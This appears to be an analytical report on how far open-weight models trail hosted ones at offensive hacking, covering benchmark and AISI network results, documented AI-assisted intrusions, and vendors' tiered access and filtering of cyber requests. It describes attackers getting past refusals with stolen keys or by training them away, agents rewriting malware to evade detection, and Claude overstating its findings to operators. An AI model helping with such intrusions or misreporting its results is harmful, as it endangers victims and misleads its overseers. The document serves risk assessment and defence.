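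The model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost was about $1,000 per version. No provider of the model, including Z.AI, refused or blocked the work.

This target is harder than the one in the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, which ran only the JavaScript engine, because the exploit here had to get past the protections of the whole browser. But GLM-5.3 could pick the easiest of all the flaws for which Mozilla had published fixes, while Xiao and colleagues assigned 18 particular flaws.

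The $1,000 leaves out most of what Epoch spent. Computing for the Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. The lower figure is right for somebody who already has a working set-up and wants the next exploit, while the higher one is closer to what a newcomer would pay. A newcomer might need less if they copied Epoch's methods, or more if they lacked its skill.

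Six successes out of six are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same undisclosed vulnerability, together with one that had a published fix. GLM-5.3 had evidently found a zero-day and could then reuse it. Mozilla fixed that zero-day in version 159.0 on 27 October, and the experiment does not show how long the model would need to find another.

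Similar attacks on Chrome failed after Epoch had spent around $100,000 on computing. The large budget makes this failure informative, although Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that even with the Firefox result, the attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it.

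Epoch ran no hosted model on the same six versions, so the study doesn't measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. But it shows that a model a few months behind the best ones could already break into an up-to-date browser, which makes the other estimates easier to interpret.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI published the latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, on 8 December 2026, answering the question it had left open in July. The tests used three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, represented the best hosted models of that month. It ran without its safeguards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it and refused nothing.

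Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker ways of logging in switched off. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced it starts outside, with no login details and only a vulnerable website to attack. The third network was Zero Energy. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

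| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed; step 20 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None of 10 completed; step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

Three successes against two are only moderate evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos 5, and they do not show that it is better. If Mythos 5 really succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 20 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well about 22 per cent of the time with ten attempts each. The average number of steps is more convincing because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

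AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held at four to seven months. Faisal puts it at about four and a half months for this pair of models. The open-weight models had therefore repeated the spring jump after about the same delay as for smaller improvements. AISI did not test exploit development this time, so the result does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had also closed the large gap on ExploitBench.

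Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, also reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Faisal states more clearly that a run that succeeded used about $42 of computing. That figure excludes the seven failed runs on Doing Life, so it is not the full cost of getting a success.

An attacker has to pay for them too. With three successes in ten attempts, each success comes with 7/3 failures on average. The cost per success is then

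$42 + (7/3) × the cost of a failed run

If a failed run also costs $42, each success costs $140. Failed runs usually cost more because they use up their whole allowance, here 200 million tokens. At $84 per failed run, each success costs $238. On Doing Life Advanced, where nine runs failed for one that succeeded, the same two assumptions give $420 and $798. The true cost of a success could therefore be three to 19 times the published number.

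The cost is even less certain because there were so few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.25 to 45 per cent, so at $42 per run, a success would cost between about $95 and more than $16,000. A gang hoping for a $50,000 ransom could afford most of that range. But the $42 figure can't be used to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with a hosted model, and AISI gave no such figure for Mythos 5.

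### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because the tasks differ. Open-weight models do best at finding flaws and worst at the last stages of an exploit. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found in June that GLM-5.2 was on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Yet the model scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, detected flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 for a seventh of the cost but remained behind the best hosted models. The gap may matter little to an attacker who only needs to find simple flaws in neglected software.

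A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks to measure how long a task could be, in hours of human work, before a model usually failed. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind hosted ones, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. The limit on how many tokens a model may use can matter more than this gap.

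But when the researchers allowed GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress. A token limit that suits one model better than another could easily hide or create a five-month gap. AISI checked this for its short tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same hosted models.

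The harness has a similar effect, because testers often develop it with the hosted models they know best, and an open-weight model that behaves differently may do poorly in it. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of general ability, adds that outside companies that host open-weight models may run them in a degraded form, which would make the gap look bigger. An attacker could spend weeks adapting a harness to one model, so the best result anyone can get is a better guide to the danger than a typical one.

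The same analysis also found an error in the other direction, since the general gap was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. ExploitBench is public and AISI's networks are not, so Z.AI's high rank on ExploitBench deserves more caution than Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on Doing Life.

The measured gap also depends on which hosted model the tester picks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. An open-weight model that equalled it in October would be six months behind by release dates, but a month ahead of where that trend would have put the best hosted models. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level, but Epoch's index puts it five points lower.

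AISI's December test has the same weakness. It shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro was comparable to a hosted model from June, but Kimi might also match one from July or August, which would make the gap shorter. On Raschka's index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. The gap is probably shorter in general ability than in cybersecurity, but comparing these two results exaggerates the difference, because Raschka looked for the earliest hosted model with an equal score, while AISI chose its comparison model in advance.

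### What sets the length of the gap

One possible explanation is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A developer can send a hosted model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than working out how to build the ability from scratch, but it cannot start until the hosted model is available, so one would expect a delay of some months.

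Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but there is little direct evidence for this. Z.AI did not respond when Axios asked about it. Similar behaviour in two models can also have innocent causes, since developers train on much of the same public text, which now includes a lot of writing by other models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that training on Claude's answers could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release, but it completed none of 41 exploits. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain very few exploits. A model trained on those answers would do well on ordinary tests and badly on ExploitBench.

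The pattern is consistent with distillation but would also appear without distillation. Writing complete exploits was the newest of these abilities, and a developer that is behind will be furthest behind on the abilities the leaders developed most recently. Moonshot may also have put little effort into teaching this skill.

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that distillation cannot be the whole explanation. Z.AI released it about two months after GLM-5.2, and the company's own tests showed the largest gains in programming and cybersecurity. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, those gains came from further training of GLM-5.2 on practice tasks. Models built the practice environments and, for some tasks, the scoring. A separate model checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.AI trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished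 one.

Exploit development suits this kind of training because, as Heelan noted, a program can check the results. A developer can therefore use computing power to train a model to write exploits without copying anyone's answers. However, this account comes from Z.AI and covers only the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 had learned from American models, the later training would have built on what it learned from them.

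If distillation determines the gap, hosted developers could lengthen it by detecting the accounts that collect answers and withholding the most dangerous answers. If practice matters more, the gap depends on how much computing power open-weight developers have and how quickly they can build good tasks, and blocking outputs would delay them less. GLM-5.3 quickly improved at writing exploits, the kind of output that hosted developers block most, which is evidence that practice matters more for this skill.

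The gap also depends on when developers choose to publish weights. Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, which lengthened the gap even though the model's ability was unchanged. A single developer could undo such a delay by publishing a similarly capable model immediately.

Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best hosted models in 2027. If AISI's lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match the best hosted models of early December 2026 between April and July 2027. The Centre's forecast allows for a longer lag. The best hosted models now include the two from OpenAI that took over Zero Energy, where Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts.

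## Reports of real attacks: who has used models to exploit software

Attackers had been using weaker models on real networks for more than a year by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Most accounts of these attacks come from companies that develop models or sell security products. The attackers range from people who could barely program to intelligence services, and their skill affected how much they could achieve with a model.

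### Attackers with little skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the UK who advertised ransomware on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, and a full kit with a control panel cost $800. Claude wrote the encryption and the parts that avoid security software, which the seller apparently could not have written or repaired alone. The seller decided what to build, kept asking for improvements and did the marketing. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the seller used or how many kits sold. Ransomware locks files only after somebody has broken in, so Claude did the work of a programmer here rather than an exploit writer.

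The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, helped the criminal move through networks, sorted the stolen data and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

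This criminal was probably not a beginner. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods for taking over a company's network. Claude made many of the decisions within those instructions, including which data to take. The case is weaker evidence that a model can replace skill than that it can do much of a gang's work, such as reading stolen files to set a ransom.

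Amazon has the best evidence about an attacker of limited skill, because its investigators found the attacker's notes on an unprotected server. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker tried common passwords on management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, and Amazon saw no exploitation of a FortiGate vulnerability.

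Models from at least two commercial providers, which Amazon does not name, wrote the attacker's tools and step-by-step plans. In one case the attacker gave a model a map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further into it. The attacker ran the tools and took over the central account systems of several organisations.

The attacker's attempts to exploit software flaws mostly failed. Some targets had installed the fixes, and others were running versions that did not have the flaw. AWS says the attacker could not compile custom exploits or work out why an exploit had failed, and moved on to easier victims. The novices in RAND's trial had a similar problem with chatbots. An attacker using one of the later agents might not have got stuck in the same places.

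### States and suspected states

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted what it found.

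The operators chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work, which Anthropic inferred from the number and speed of requests, and does not measure how much of the skill Claude contributed. The operators had built a harness that divided each attack into tasks and tracked the results, mostly using free tools that professional testers also use. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. A state group presumably had people who could do the work by hand, so Claude mainly increased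 how much work the group could do in a given time.

A Russian campaign used models to automate part of evading detection. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if they did, rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Irregular found little improvement in stealth between two recent OpenAI models, but rewriting malware in this way doesn't require much judgement inside a victim's network, because an attacker can run security products on their own machine and try again as often as necessary.

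Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. People chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions. The group got in mainly through phishing, so better exploits don't explain the campaign's success. Anthropic says the attackers in its cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no such activity on Fable or Mythos.

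Agents ran more of the operation in the attack on Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli security company, published its findings on the attack in August 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the agents compromised 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. When the agents needed a new method, they searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques that suited the target's systems.

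People had built and tuned this system. Dream said that making such a system work takes much more than running a model, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The article describes the models as open-source without naming them, and says the attackers ran them in Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available harnesses.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, so Dream is not the only source for it. The attackers' identity is less certain. CyberScoop describes them as suspected Chinese hackers, but SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream has formally confirmed their identity or country. A capable criminal group could also have wanted personnel records.

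Two other attacks on governments are similar. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the security company Hunt.io describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which an agent explored the ministry's network largely by itself. The operator had supplied stolen passwords and exploit code for several known flaws. Trend Micro, another security company, found that a group compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026, with an agent helping at every stage from the first break-in to moving between machines.

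### Zero-days outside the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check a system makes after a password. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix.

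Google believes that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google does not think the model was its own Gemini and has not identified another. Google's conclusion therefore probably rests on the exploit rather than on a record of what the criminals asked a model to do. This leaves it unclear how much of the work the model did, because an expert who used a model to tidy up the code and a novice who had a model do everything could leave similar files behind.

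The criminals planned the campaign, but SiliconANGLE reports that errors in how they set up the exploit probably kept it from working properly. Google says only that its own discovery may have prevented wide use. The case shows that criminals could obtain a zero-day with a model's help, but not that they could profit from it. With a flaw that removes only the second check, they would usually still need passwords.

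Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about the people in two cases. One involved a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, that included two undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. They set up agents that examined the software of firewalls and similar devices day and night, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

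CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarizes Anthropic's view as being that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. The students' case supports this only in part. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, and building such a workflow takes some knowledge. Anthropic also calls that month's zero-days only "possible". But it reports that the operators validated, in their own lab, several unknown flaws in a major security product, and that the same research produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices. It does not say how long those exploits took. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that one exploit takes six to eighteen months, so even a few from a month's search would be a large change.

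The other case is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. Claude helped to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, which the activist used successfully on at least four sites. In total, the activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic presents this as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, but its report doesn't describe what this person could do without Claude. They chose the targets, built a tool to find and test stolen access keys, and kept the campaign going for a month. Claude clearly saved them a great deal of labour, but it is unclear whether it also supplied skill they lacked.

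### What these reports leave out

Anthropic appears often in these cases because it publishes long reports about its own users, so its frequent appearance is not evidence that attackers prefer Claude. A provider can read the requests that reach its own models, but it usually cannot see what happens on the victim's network or what the attacker asks another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its account of the Chinese campaign. It published no server addresses or file signatures from that campaign that outsiders could have used to check its findings, but its 2026 report includes such details for several groups.

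An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately has no account for anyone to inspect. Researchers learned about the Thai intrusion and the firewall campaign from files on servers that anyone could open. Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the Taiwan attack. People who leave their files on open servers are probably more careless than the average attacker, and may be less skilled. A competent group running an open-weight model on its own machines could easily be missing from the record.

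The companies that publish these reports also have something to sell. Dream sells cyber defence to governments. Google's statement about the criminal zero-day promotes two of its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic ended its 2025 espionage report by calling Claude crucial for defence. These commercial interests give companies a reason to describe the most alarming cases and to emphasise the role of AI in them. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. The commercial interests don't make the incidents false, and it is awkward for a developer to expose a dangerous use of its own product.

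### More attackers or more attacks

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

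Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations, but a rising share of risky accounts cannot establish that. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and one person can open several accounts. The researchers also accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

They found that the user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Unskilled users therefore often asked for the same dangerous kinds of help as skilled ones. However, the score measures how worrying the use was, not whether an attack succeeded. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines in a victim's network.

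Counts of exploited flaws had not risen sharply by the end of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploitation, counted 768 flaws first reported as exploited in 2024 and 884 in 2025. This 15 per cent increase was smaller than the 20 per cent increase of the year before, when models were much weaker. The number of newly published flaws also rose by about 20 per cent in 2025, to roughly 48,000. Google's count of zero-days was lower in 2025 than in 2023.

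Attackers became faster, but much of the change came too early for AI to explain it. Mandiant found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 29 per cent of the exploited flaws it counted for 2025 by the day the flaws were made public, compared with 24 per cent in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2023. These figures end before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so they are little help in judging what those models have done.

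Such totals are also a poor count of attackers. Each flaw counts once, whether one group uses it or a hundred do. The break-ins at more than 600 firewalls don't count, because the attacker used passwords rather than a flaw.

The individual cases show more clearly that existing attackers are using models to do more. Several people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group already known for stealing data and extorting its owners, used Claude to search for exposed passwords and keys. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all the work in that attack.

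The Chinese and Russian state campaigns fit the same pattern. The ransomware seller and perhaps the attacker in Amazon's report are more likely to be newcomers, since they depended on models for work they could not do themselves. Neither is known to have written a successful exploit. The published cases are therefore good evidence that existing attackers are attacking more, but weaker evidence that new people have started to exploit software.

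### "Black October" and the Binance theft

In October 2026 so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert names PHP2Shell and GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, among the disclosures. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain.

These disclosures do not show that anybody has used the flaws. Many may have come from defenders searching with the new models, and Lambert thinks the strain on responders looks like "the system working". But every disclosure creates an n-day, and responders can handle only so many urgent fixes at once. Attacks could therefore rise after the disclosures even if attackers found none of the flaws themselves.

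A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.AI released that model's weights. After Black October he largely kept to this view but wrote that he was nervous about it. A month is not long for a criminal group to set up a new model and carry out intrusions, and for somebody to notice and report them, so the quiet period was only weak evidence of safety.

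In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lambert cautioned that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such losses, though the theft came so soon after the disclosures that it was easy to blame on AI. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, whose hackers had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

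The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this reading, the thieves took over something that already had access to Binance's systems, much as they might have taken over an employee's account. That is a serious risk for companies that use such tools, but it isn't evidence that a model gave the thieves skills they lacked. The thieves may still have used models while preparing, for example to run the interviews, but the published findings don't establish this.

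### Saxe's argument about private use

Saxe argued in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was a bigger security emergency than Mythos. Until then, he wrote, attackers who wanted a capable agent had to use a hosted model, which meant "hiding in a panopticon". They could open accounts under false names and perhaps get round the model's refusals, but the developer kept a record, and if it discovered them later it would learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk kept attackers from making full use of agents.

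GLM-5.2 removed the risk because a group with eight H200 chips could run it privately and train away its refusals. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, and harnesses for them, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He wanted defenders to get the best hosted models more quickly, even if some attackers got them too.

A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 would help them. But he also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen in real use were not very good, and that attackers did not yet have the skill to work on the much larger scale they wanted.

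On 30 July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking individual had used a DeepSeek model in the Hermes harness to attack systems exposed to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the attacker also exploited some flaws by hand. The attacker had set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex too, but used neither for attacks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* cites OpenAI as saying that Codex's safeguards blocked prohibited requests and that the company eventually disabled a linked account.

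This supports the idea that attackers turn to open-weight models after being refused. It supports Saxe's point about secrecy less strongly, because the attacker had been willing to try hosted models. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so someone may still have kept a record of their use. The agent eventually exposed the whole operation by starting a file server.

The attack also achieved little for its size. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports 460 targets and three compromised systems, a success rate of about 0.7 per cent. Some campaigns that used Claude had fewer targets and got into more of them:

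| Campaign | Model | Targets | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Claude | About 30 | A handful |
| Chinese-speaking group with two students, 2026 | Claude | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Lone activist, 2026 | Claude | 42 | At least 14 |
| Lone operator in Unit 42's report, 2026 | DeepSeek | 460 | 3 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The activist chose particular organisations and may have spent days on each, while the DeepSeek agent tried known flaws on a long list of exposed systems. Three successes may also be enough for a criminal who can accept failure on nearly every target. The Taiwan attack is a better example of what open models can do, and it required a carefully built harness.

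The cases fit Saxe's account of hosted models less well, because several attackers hid by using other people's accounts, which was cheaper than buying a server. The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. For about three weeks, ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack others. A Russian-speaking group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It failed, but evidently thought a better hosted model was worth the risk of exposure.

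Criminals also already sell access to models, but in these cases they sell stolen accounts for hosted models. Some sellers cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

Saxe could reply that Anthropic did eventually read what these attackers had done, which is the danger he described, and that attackers who took that danger seriously would not appear in Anthropic's records. Most of the cases also date from before GLM-5.2 came out. Part of his argument holds for the best hosted models, since no known criminal intrusion has used Mythos. But more of the attackers in these reports used the public versions of Claude than used any open-weight model.

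If attackers are now switching from hosted models to models on their own machines, investigators should find more harnesses set up for local models, and developers should find fewer skilled attackers among the accounts they ban. The study by Guru and colleagues could serve as a baseline for the banned accounts, because its data end in March 2026, three months before the release of GLM-5.2.

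## Access rules for hosted models and how well they have held

Guru and colleagues studied accounts already banned from Claude, but a ban is usually the last control a developer applies. By the time a customer asks for an exploit, the developer has decided what that account may do, which model will answer, and which filters will check the request.

### One request from two customers

To show how its safeguards work, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's response to a request for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The wording of the request reveals little about intent, because a company checking whether its own site is vulnerable might ask for the same thing as a criminal who has found a vulnerable site.

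If the request comes from an ordinary customer, who has supplied little more than an email address and a way to pay, two layers can stop it. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and also runs filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, that check what the customer asks and what the model answers. In OpenAI's example, the model might refuse and offer defensive help, such as a program to check which version of React a site is running. Otherwise, the customer would see a warning that flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and explained how to apply for vetted access.

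Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 work in two stages, according to SC Media. A probe checks the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything the probe flags. Presumably this keeps costs down, because the more careful check runs on only a small part of the traffic. When the filters block a request, the customer gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

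The developer can also search past conversations for patterns of misuse and ban or restrict accounts. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Now suppose a professional penetration tester makes the same request. The tester has applied for access, proved who they are and described their work, and the developer has given their account a tier of permission. If that tier covers exploit development, the filters let the request through to a model that will probably answer it. The developer records the exchange, its staff may review anything that automated monitoring flags, and it can withdraw the tier.

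OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the effect of these layers. The company tested its models at different levels of access on a set of advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary customers' access and 2.0 per cent with vetted customers' access, which removed the filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, completed 57.3 per cent, and its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

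Removing the filters made little difference here because the model's own refusals had already stopped nearly every request. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would stop someone who got around those refusals. It also counts any answer, even a wrong one. But it does show how much depends on vetting. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the prompt requests a tool that gets past a Mac's password store to read a browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, though nothing in the request showed whose Mac it was.

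### The tiers

OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI describes as a framework based on identity and trust. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, planned defensive work and workspace, and approval is not automatic. The filters refused vetted users of GPT-5.5 less often. According to SecurityBrief UK, a smaller group, under stricter verification and monitoring, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive on security requests.

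In August 2026 OpenAI divided the scheme, by then part of a programme called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates from all the leading models. Anthropic moved to three tiers in October.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters, for defensive work |
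| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research and testing exploits |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI's strongest security model |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Exploit development and authorised penetration testing |
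| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Vetted users of GPT-5.6-Cyber benefited more from its fewer refusals than from any added skill. OpenAI had trained it to find zero-days and build exploit chains, and it beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one test of exploit building. But Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limits.

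GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a larger step. OpenAI reported that the model turned 948 Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Part of that gain must come from GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI built it on, so a comparison with Astra would better show what the restricted model adds. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on its own scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern about what attackers could do with it. Customers need Daybreak Red access, a further approval and company-managed logins, and pay $20 per million input tokens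 and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*.

Anthropic separates its models by name as well as by tier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong filters and gave Mythos, which has fewer filters, to a small group of defenders in Project Glasswing, its restricted-release programme. Since October, all three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* have had access to later versions of Mythos, with filters that depend on the tier.

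To get Defense Access, an individual needs a paid subscription, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. These rules are considerably looser than in June, when only selected organisations could use Mythos. The check verifies identity much better than intent, but it discourages criminals who don't want a company to have their ID. The tier also excludes exploit development.

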